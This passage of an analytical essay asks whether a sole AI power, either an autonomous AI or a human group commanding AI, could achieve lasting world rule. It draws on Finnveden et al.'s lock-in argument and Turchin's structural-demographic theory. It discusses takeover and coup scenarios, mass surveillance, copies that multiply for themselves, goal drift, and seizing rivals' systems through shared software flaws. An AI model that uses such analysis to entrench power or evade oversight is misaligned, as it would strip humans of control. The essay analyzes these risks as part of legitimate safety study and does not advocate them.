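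### The case for lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue more confidently in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and lock-in is a state of affairs that, once reached, is very likely to last for a very long time.

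They go through four reasons why governments have fallen or changed in the past.

| Source of instability | Historical example | Why it might not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and copies can replace lost ones |
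| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | One side would already be too strong for an invention to reverse |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and officials |

Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without invading it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. The subjects of a worldwide power would have no outsiders to compare themselves with. Bostrom expects this corrective, among others, to disappear.

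The effect of ageing is less clear. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist states. But according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg, the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years if people didn't age. Dictators evidently lose power for many other reasons, so a group of humans who didn't age would still face most of the dangers rulers face now.

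For AI systems, storage is the easier part of the problem. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 percent chance of damage, independent of the other copies. With three copies, the chance that a majority are damaged is about 3 in 10,000, and with five it is about 1 in 100,000. Copies in one building wouldn't be independent, because a fire could destroy them all, so the institution would have to spread them around the world.

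Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in is feasible but leave open how likely it is, since perhaps almost nobody would choose to create an institution they could never change. They are most confident about preserving information and about protecting an institution that already dominates the world. They are less certain that engineers could give AI systems the intended goals (alignment) and that the systems would keep those goals. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of change.

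Their confidence also depends on how long the stability must last. They are especially confident that an institution could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stopping all progress. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel and might involve meeting a powerful alien civilization. Leaving aside the danger from aliens, they think even this is more likely possible than not.

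Much of their conclusion follows from their assumptions. When they argue that nobody could overthrow a dominant institution, they assume it already has uncontested military and economic power and can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems. An institution like that would be hard to overthrow, but historical evidence can't show whether anyone could build it. Their list of past dangers, which they acknowledge is incomplete, includes rebellion but not the growth in population, elite numbers and state costs that, according to structural-demographic theory, leads to rebellion.

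### Whether the hazard would rise or fall

Removing most dangers is not enough for lock-in. Suppose a state faces four separate dangers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending it in any year, so it lasts about 250 years on average. If AI removes three of them, the average rises to about 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the state would have to keep its total risk of ending below about 7 in 10 million a year.

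A young institution would not need to be that safe from the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant group could first invest enough to stay secure for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for a few centuries, and so on. Hanson's argument implies the opposite, that accumulated complexity makes an institution harder to repair as it ages. The table shows how much this difference matters, with the hazard starting at 0.5 percent a year in each case.

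| What happens to the hazard | Chance of lasting 200 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 50 years | Less than 1% | Practically none |
| Stays constant | 37% | Less than 1% |
| Halves every 50 years | 71% | 70% |

In the last row, nearly all the danger comes early, and an institution that survives its first two centuries will probably never fall. No unified empire achieved this. Several had long periods of peace, but peace let the population, the elite and the cost of government grow. A sole AI power could lower its hazard over time only if its success didn't create similar pressures.

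Three human features drove those pressures in past empires: new generations, private interests and dependence on human labor. The next table shows where each mattered. Its entries, and the conclusions about AI drawn from them, are inferences from how the mechanisms worked in agrarian empires.

| Mechanism | New generations or heirs | Private interests | Human labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers outgrow resources | Needed | Not needed | Made overcrowding a fiscal problem |
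| Aspirants outnumber posts | Make it worse | Needed | Makes aspirants more dangerous |
| Costs outgrow income | Not needed | Make it worse | Made a deficit dangerous |
| Supporters defect | Not needed | Usually the motive | Gave soldiers and officials their power |
| Subjects revolt | Not needed | Needed | Gave subjects much of their power |

### Numbers outgrowing resources

In an agrarian empire, nobody decided how large the population should be. Each family had children for its own reasons, and together they filled the land. An autonomous AI system could decide how many copies of itself to run. Malthus's argument would not apply if all the copies shared one goal, because they would stop multiplying when the chips and electricity for another copy were worth more than its contribution.

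It would apply again if some copies multiplied for their own benefit. Suppose one copy in a billion duplicated itself every year, its duplicates did the same, and the number of other copies stayed constant. After 30 years, the self-copying kind would make up half the total. In Turchin's demographic-fiscal model, a population that could double every year would avoid a deficit only if its resources grew by nearly a fifth every year. An AI power could not build hardware fast enough to keep up, so it would have to control copying directly.

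Finnveden and colleagues think this control is feasible. Viruses evolve because errors in copying their genes produce variation, whereas digital error correction can make copying errors extremely rare. Copies would still differ somewhat because they would do different work and learn different things, but the institution could reset them often and watch for any that replicated themselves. Bostrom goes further and expects that a singleton could change which traits help its members multiply, so that harmful traits stopped spreading.

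A human group would not fully control the size of the population it ruled, but population growth would no longer threaten its income in the same way. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects that with capable AI and humanoid robots, a country's output, innovation and military power would no longer depend on the size of its population. A ruler who lived on the output of machines could then remain rich while most people became poor. Popular immiseration and fiscal distress usually grew together in farming states, but under such a ruler one could grow without the other.

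Carvalho describes an extreme possibility, not a forecast. In this scenario, total output might shrink rather than boom as expected, because machines replace people. But the ruling group might hardly notice, as long as the machines kept producing what it wanted.

### Aspirants outnumbering posts

Turchin has applied his theory of elites to AI, though he writes about the near-future United States, not a sole AI power. He starts with horses, which engines replaced on roads and farms. Between 1900 and 1960, the American horse population fell from 21 million to 3 million. Society hardly noticed, because horses had no social power and could not rebel.

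People who lose their work have more power than horses did, but often not enough to threaten a government. Turchin points to American men without college degrees, whose real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s. Without leaders, he argues, they could do little more than vote for populists. AI differs from earlier machines because it also threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and contacts to organize. He worries most about lawyers. Their number per thousand Americans rose from 1.5 in 1970 to 4 in 2010, and he cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work. He expects a severe shock lasting perhaps a decade, after which people will learn to work with the machines. Small Wars Journal (2025) published a similar warning, based on Turchin's theory, about a collapse in elite employment.

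Mounk rejects the premise that America has a surplus elite, mainly because most graduates earn good incomes. That evidence comes from a labor market in which professional jobs still exist, so it would do little to support his objection if AI removed those jobs. But Turchin's figures don't show that AI will remove them. A firm that automates 44 percent of its legal work might dismiss lawyers, but it might also lower its prices and take on more cases.

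The example of the horses suggests a limit to Turchin's warning. Unemployed lawyers are dangerous while governments still depend on voters, soldiers and officials, because the lawyers can win those people over. If AI systems did all the work and all the fighting, the lawyers' position would be much closer to that of the horses. Automation could therefore increase the risk of revolt while a human group was taking power and reduce it afterward. Unlike horses, though, people can plan, keep secrets and build weapons even when nobody needs their labor.

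Competition inside the ruling group would continue. Suppose ten people command the AI systems and each has three children who expect a place. The second generation has 30 candidates for ten places. If all 30 also have three children with the same expectation, the third generation has 90. The group could share wealth more easily than command, since machines can produce more goods but not more places at the top.

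Ending ageing would prevent disputes over succession, but it would also make promotion rarer. If ten rulers each serve for 30 years, a place opens every three years on average, compared with every 30 years if they each serve for 300. People with little hope of promotion have more reason to remove a ruler by force.

An autonomous AI system would face this problem only if its copies wanted positions for themselves. Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human brain might want them and come into conflict, because each would care about its own happiness. They think engineers could give a newly designed system goals that all its copies share. If that worked, a copy that lost its job to a better one would have no grievance, and elite overproduction could not occur.

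### Costs outgrowing income

Of the five mechanisms, resource limits depend least on human nature because they apply to any power, whatever its goals. An autonomous AI system would need chips, electricity, repairs and defenses, and it would need to check its own work. If these needs grew faster than its output, it could fall into deficit.

Some of the upkeep would grow slowly. Finnveden and colleagues explain that protecting a long computation from hardware errors requires extra hardware in proportion to the logarithm of the number of operations. If a computation grows from a million steps to a trillion, the extra hardware per step only doubles. Hanson's account of tangled software suggests that other upkeep would grow faster, because each change to a large system takes more work than the one before.

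Surveillance could be the largest expense. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which one AI system watches each person all the time. By their figures, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $87,600 a year. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output.

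But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade in the estimates the paper cites. The total cost would have to fall about 700-fold to reach $1 trillion a year, which would take roughly 12 years at the fastest rate and 37 at the slowest if the trend continued. The paper notes that current chip designs are approaching physical limits, but predicts that AI will speed up progress. It also says a dominant institution would probably need far less surveillance than this.

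Deficits were dangerous because people stopped obeying a state that could not pay them. Unpaid soldiers mutinied, and officials took bribes or kept the taxes they collected. An autonomous AI system could shut down some of its copies to save money, and copies with no private interests would not resist. A shortage would weaken the system but would not turn its army against it. Wars and indemnities also caused most of the growth in late Qing spending, and a sole AI power would have no equal rival to fight.

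For a human group, the danger of decay depends on how much human administration survives. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that AGI does not promise a post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, the group would still have to pay officials, who could cheat it. Even without officials, its members could spend more and more on competing with one another, as Turchin expects elites to do when places at the top become scarce.

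### Supporters defecting

Every past ruler needed the cooperation of other people. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to carry out policy. These people can refuse an order, warn its victims or join the other side. The Tang, for example, lost control of their provinces after a frontier general turned his troops against the dynasty.

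An autonomous AI system would have no human supporters to lose. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that loyal AI systems would protect a ruler from rebellions involving the army or security forces. The ruler would then depend completely on the loyalty of those systems, a weakness that both forms of sole AI power would share.

Error correction can preserve a stored goal, but it can't prevent a system from changing its goals as it learns. An AI system has to keep learning about the world, and if its goals are bound up with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be, new experience could alter them. Finnveden and colleagues propose that an institution reset its systems often, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and revive unchanged copies to judge difficult questions. A majority vote among copies can also cancel random changes, but not a change that affects most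 of them in the same way.

Shared software flaws create a similar danger. If an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw present in every copy, a million copies are no safer than one. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about threats to a dominant institution, since a single attack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralized. A power could reduce this risk by running several different systems, but these might be more likely to disagree than identical copies.

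A human group faces a further danger from its own members. *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. After a takeover, people in these positions would still be best placed to seize power from one another. Someone with secret access to an AI army might be able to rebel alone, without the thousands of soldiers a general needs today.

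Rules for sharing command could make this worse. If five people control the systems by majority vote, any three can exclude the other two, and then two of the remaining three can exclude the third. Requiring unanimity would prevent such purges but let any one member block every decision. The group could instead have the AI systems enforce an agreement that no member could change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest this as a way for people with different values to make a lasting compromise. It would end the struggle for command because the group would no longer hold it, and the result would be close to an autonomous AI system.

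A human group could also lose control gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that decision-makers will hand more and more work to AI because those who refuse will lose to those who don't. A group without outside rivals would feel less of this pressure, but its members could still use AI against each other. Carvalho expects that people who have to compete with AI may stop investing in difficult skills. If the rulers' children did the same, they might inherit the right to command without the ability to judge what the AI systems were doing. This resembles the traditional Chinese story of capable founders and weak heirs.

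### Subjects revolting

Subjects can hurt a government by withholding something it needs, such as taxes, labor or military service, or by attacking it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and economies have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A sole AI power that produced its own energy, goods and weapons would lose nothing if its subjects went on strike. Finnveden and colleagues likewise conclude that people could harm a dominant institution only by doing something actively destructive.

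The political stress index gives a similar result, since it stays low while the state has plenty of money, however poor and angry people are. Goldstone and Turchin designed the index for states that depended on human taxpayers and soldiers, so applying it to an AI power extends their theory in a way that hasn't been tested. The index also doesn't directly measure the balance of force. A well-funded state can still lose to its subjects if its army refuses to fight, which an automated army with reliable goals would not do.

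Successful attacks would also be harder to organize. The Taiping rebels could compete with Qing troops, who had similar weapons and were often worse led. Against a sole AI power, rebels would need weapons that could do damage worldwide, or a flaw that disabled most of its systems. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution would mainly have to control access to such weapons and stop anyone from leaving to build a rival power in space. It could probably let its subjects hold any political opinions, since opinions alone would not threaten it.

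The two forms could treat their subjects very differently. An autonomous AI system might have the goal of protecting people, or of carrying out what they vote for, and people could then change policy even though they could not overthrow it. If its goals gave no weight to human welfare, people's discontent would not matter to it. Members of a human group might have friends and relatives among their subjects, which would give some of them a reason to share power or change sides. Carvalho fears, however, that elites would cut their ties with everyone else and withdraw into isolated households served by machines.

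Fear of revolt has often led rulers to make concessions. Carvalho argues that industrial countries built welfare states partly to avert socialist revolutions, and that elites who no longer needed workers would have a reason to undo those reforms. Under the late Qing, falling living standards helped cause a rebellion that the government could not ignore. A sole AI power with reliable systems could leave its subjects in the same poverty for centuries without a rebellion, so the end of the secular cycle would not necessarily improve their lives.

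### Stagnation without collapse

The methods that would prevent a fall could also cause stagnation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could guard against changes in its goals by avoiding unfamiliar arguments, stopping research in philosophy or, at the extreme, halting all technological progress. Such a halt would also prevent much of the software decay that Hanson attributes to new features and changing conditions. But a power that stopped learning would be less prepared for problems its designers had not foreseen. Carvalho cites Edmund Burke's warning that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself.

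A sole AI power could try to keep some of the benefits of competition. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within its territory, so that one could learn from another's success. Hanson's comparison with open industries supports this idea. But experiments teach most when people can act on the results, and a society free to adopt better technology or institutions might become strong enough to challenge the center. An autonomous AI system could limit these experiments without favoring any of them, if its goals allowed it, while members of a human group would be tempted to protect the ones that benefited them.

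## Whether power would be unified again after a sole AI power broke up

China regained lasting unity 369 years after the Han fell, while western Europe never reunited after Rome. If a sole AI power broke up, either could happen, and much would depend on what replaced it. It could split into AI systems that still shared the same goals, or into AI systems or human groups whose goals differed. It could also collapse altogether, leaving human states or rival AI systems in control.

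These break-ups would probably have different causes. A disaster that cut the links between continents would separate the copies of an autonomous AI system without changing their goals. The parts would have different goals if experience had changed the copies in one region, or if a human group had quarreled and divided its AI systems among its members. A complete collapse might follow an attack on a software flaw that every copy shared.

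A coalition of states that controlled AI together could also split. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, argues for fixed voting shares in such a coalition. Populations, human or digital, might grow very fast after AGI, so under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could seize power. But fixed shares would become unfair as populations changed. If two members began with equal votes and populations and one grew fourfold while the other stayed the same size, each citizen of the larger member would have a quarter of the voting power of a citizen of the smaller, and the larger member might prefer to leave. The note also recommends that the first arrangement expire after a set number of years. If the members could not agree on a new one, they might separate, each with some of the technology.

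### Which of China's conditions would return

Parts of a divided AI power that had the same goals would have little reason to fight, so they could merge as soon as they could communicate again. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, considers a similar problem for civilizations that carry the same values to distant regions of space. These civilizations might develop different ways of pursuing their goals, but rules set before they separated could settle the differences when they met. Two halves of an AI system on Earth could use the same method.

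Reunification would be harder if the goals were complicated. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with very complex goals would probably want one central source to interpret them, because if each part kept its own version, the versions might come to differ slightly and bring the parts into conflict. A break-up would cut some parts off from that source, and the longer it lasted, the more likely it is that parts that once shared the same goals would end up with different ones.

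The table applies four conditions from Chinese history to each break-up. The entries are inferences, since the Chinese evidence concerns farming states.

| Condition | Parts with the same goals | Parts with different goals | Human states or rival AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One productive core | Not needed | Possible, if one part holds most chip factories and power stations | Possible, if the factories survive |
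| Common outside threat | Not needed | Unlikely | Possible, if people unite against a surviving AI system |
| Inherited administration | Yes | Yes, in every part | Partly or wholly lost |
| Ideal of unity | Yes, if the goals call for central control | Depends on the goals | Weak, if people fear another sole power |

If the parts had different goals, a rich core would probably matter most, as it did in China. A part that held all the chip factories could keep adding AI systems while its rivals' hardware wore out. But making chips requires a long chain of suppliers. If one part had the factories and another made the machines inside them, neither could expand alone, and both would have a reason to bargain. A part could also build whatever it lacked. Its rivals could wait for it to weaken if this took 20 years, but probably not if it took six months.

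No part of the former AI power would gain an advantage from the administration it inherited, because each would have copies of the same software. Northern China, by contrast, had strengthened its taxation and conscription before it conquered the south. The parts are also unlikely to share an outside threat like the one China faced from the steppe, because the original power would have ruled the whole world. Such a threat could come from aliens, but Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which humanity probably won't see another civilization for billions of years.

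An ideal of unity might do little by itself to reunify power. Two AI systems could both have the goal of restoring central control and still fight over which of them should have it, as rival Chinese courts did.

The shared software could make conquest much faster than it was in China. Each part would know the others' systems almost as well as its own, so the first to find a common flaw might take over its rivals' machines without destroying them. Reunification could then take only days. The risk of such a takeover would shrink as each part repaired and changed its own software.

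Parts with different goals might also reunite by agreement. Suppose two parts together hold resources worth 100, the stronger would win a war 60 percent of the time, and the war would destroy 20. The winner would take the remaining 80, so the stronger part would get 48 on average by fighting and the weaker would get 32. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gave the stronger part between 48 and 68.

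Bargains like this can fail because the stronger side may break its promise once the weaker side has disarmed. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a divided ruling group could use AI systems to enforce a compromise. This might also work here if both sides gave the systems enough military power, and it would create a new central power without a conquest. But the rivals could instead design AI systems to guard a permanent border between them, which would preserve the division.

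### How a first AGI project could become a world government

After a complete collapse, several states or companies might again compete to build the most capable AI. Forethought describes how the winner of the first such race could come to rule the world. It assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably follow the goals they choose. The first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions its systems obey, and the most obvious choice would be its own governing board.

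An intelligence explosion might follow, a period of extremely fast progress in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If it went far enough, the project would have AI much more capable than any human, which would give it a large enough advantage to dominate the world. The project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing similar AI. Forethought calls these examples speculative and presents the note as work in progress.

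The size of the advantage would depend on three features of the explosion:

- its speed, or how fast AI improves
- its duration, or how long the rapid improvement lasts
- its concentration, or how far the project can continue without relying on anyone outside it

The type of project also affects how likely it is to become a world government. A private company would be the least likely, because its own government starts with far more military power and can monitor it or take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips. They might then obtain the model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI system. These threats would be less effective against a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain.

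### When every part has similar technology

Fast AI progress helps a project only if it already has a lead. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025. A seven-month lead would make the leader about 50 percent more capable if AI capability doubled every year, and 128 times as capable if it doubled every month. The lead passed from one laboratory to another 12 times between March 2023 and November 2026, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data.

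The parts of a broken-up AI power would start much closer together than this, because each would have copies of the same systems. Even if capability doubled every month, a one-week lead would give one part an advantage of only about 17 percent. A part with more chips could still pull ahead over time, so the parts would need similar resources as well as similar software to stay equal.

The sole AI power might also have invented every important technology before it broke up. No fragment could then gain a decisive advantage through research, and any new explosion would end almost immediately. Numbers, location and resources would decide who won, as they did among farming states. The result could differ if the sole AI power had stopped research to protect its goals. Its fragments would then have much left to discover, and the first to resume research might gain the kind of lead that Forethought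 describes, which could make reunification more likely.

Power would be less concentrated after most break-ups, since different parts would control the factories, mines and power stations. The exception is a break-up that left one part with a complete supply chain. The other parts would then have to act early, while they still had working AI systems of similar quality to that part's, and their threats would be more credible than those of countries with no advanced AI.

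After a complete collapse, people would also know what the winner of an AI race could do. Forethought warns that the prospect of a world government could drive excluded countries to steal model weights, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes. States that had already lived under a sole AI power would take this prospect more seriously. They might agree to prevent a second one, or they might race harder to control it. If no working government remained, a private company would face less restraint than before.

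If the collapse destroyed the chip factories, nobody could run AI on a large scale until someone rebuilt them. Meanwhile, human states would compete using older technology, and power could stay divided for as long as the rebuilding took.

### Why one outcome could become permanent

Chinese unity and division alternated for two thousand years because neither was permanent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such alternation is unlikely to continue forever. If there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, then a society will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a yearly chance s, the chance of having done so after t years is

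1 − (1 − s)^t

If s is 0.1 percent, the chance passes 50 percent after about 700 years and 99 percent after about 4,600. Even if s is 1 in 100,000, the chance passes 50 percent after about 69,000 years, which is short compared with the millions of years that life on Earth could last.

The argument depends on the yearly chance of entering a stable state not falling too fast. If it began at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the total chance of ever entering one would be only about 13 percent. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if stable states that now seem fairly likely became very unlikely for good, something must already have stabilized the world to some extent. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't favor unity, because a lasting balance among several powers or human extinction would also be stable.

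Their example of permanent division is dispersal through space. If many independent groups sent settlers in different directions, the settlers could eventually become too scattered for global coordination ever to be possible again. A sole AI power could prevent this by controlling who left Earth, but after a break-up nobody could control all departures. Each part might also hurry to leave so that it could claim resources in space before its rivals did.

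Settlers in a few neighboring solar systems could still communicate, but at five light-years a question and its answer would take ten years. Settlers spread across the Milky Way could not be governed from one place, since a message would need about 100,000 years to cross it. They might all keep pursuing the same goals if those goals were stable, but they would have no central power. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space is expected to make all but a few dozen nearby galaxies unreachable, so no power could reunify settlers across greater distances.

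The longer the parts stay divided, the more likely they are to disperse for good. Suppose a divided world has a 1 percent chance of reuniting each year and a 0.1 percent chance of dispersing for good. Dispersal will then happen first about 9 percent of the time (0.1/1.1). If reunification instead takes 369 years on average, as long as it took after the Han, that figure rises to about 27 percent.

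### The chance of ending united

A simple calculation shows how repeated unification and break-up could end. Suppose each unification becomes permanent with probability p. If it doesn't, the power breaks up, and the break-up becomes permanent with probability q. If neither happens, another unification follows. Starting from a unification, the chance U of ending united is

U = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)U

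The first term covers success at the first attempt. The second covers a failed unification followed by a temporary break-up, which puts the world back where it started. Solving for U gives

U = p/(p + q − pq)

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, U is 0.2/0.28, or 71 percent. Each round has a 28 percent chance of being the last, so there are 1/0.28, or about 3.6, unifications on average. Once the first sole AI power has broken up, the chance of ending united falls to (1 − q)U, or 64 percent, because that break-up might be permanent.

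| p | q | Chance of ending united, from the first unification | The same chance, after the first break-up | Average number of unifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 71% | 64% | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 36% | 29% | 3.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% | 66% | 34 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

When both probabilities are small, the final outcome depends mostly on their ratio, and their size determines how long power alternates between unity and division. In the last row, no break-up can be permanent, so lasting unity is certain even though four in five unifications fail.

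The calculation leaves out extinction, which a war between the parts could cause. If each break-up also had a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction, then with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1 the chance of ending united would fall from 71 to 56 percent. Permanent division and extinction would each have a 22 percent chance.

Nobody knows the real values of p and q. History provides little evidence about p. The six long-lasting unified states that Ebrey counts in China all ended, but if p were 0.2, six failures in a row would still happen about 26 percent of the time. Those states also had no way to copy loyal officials or store their founders' goals exactly. It is also uncertain whether anyone would build a permanent institution, and Finnveden and colleagues expect disagreement among the people involved to be a larger obstacle than the cost.

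The technology that raised p, the chance that a given unification is permanent, would probably also raise q, the chance that a given breakup is permanent. AI systems with reliable goals would help a united power last, but they would also help each fragment defend its territory and keep its goals. If p rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and q from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of ending united would rise only from 71 to 77 percent, while the average number of unifications would fall from 3.6 to 1.9.

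The two probabilities might also change from one round to the next. The builders of a second sole AI power could raise p by studying why the first one failed, but opponents who had studied how the first took power might prevent a second unification altogether.

Even people living under a sole AI power could not observe whether its unity was permanent. In 750 the Tang had ruled a united China for more than a century, but the An Lushan rebellion began five years later.
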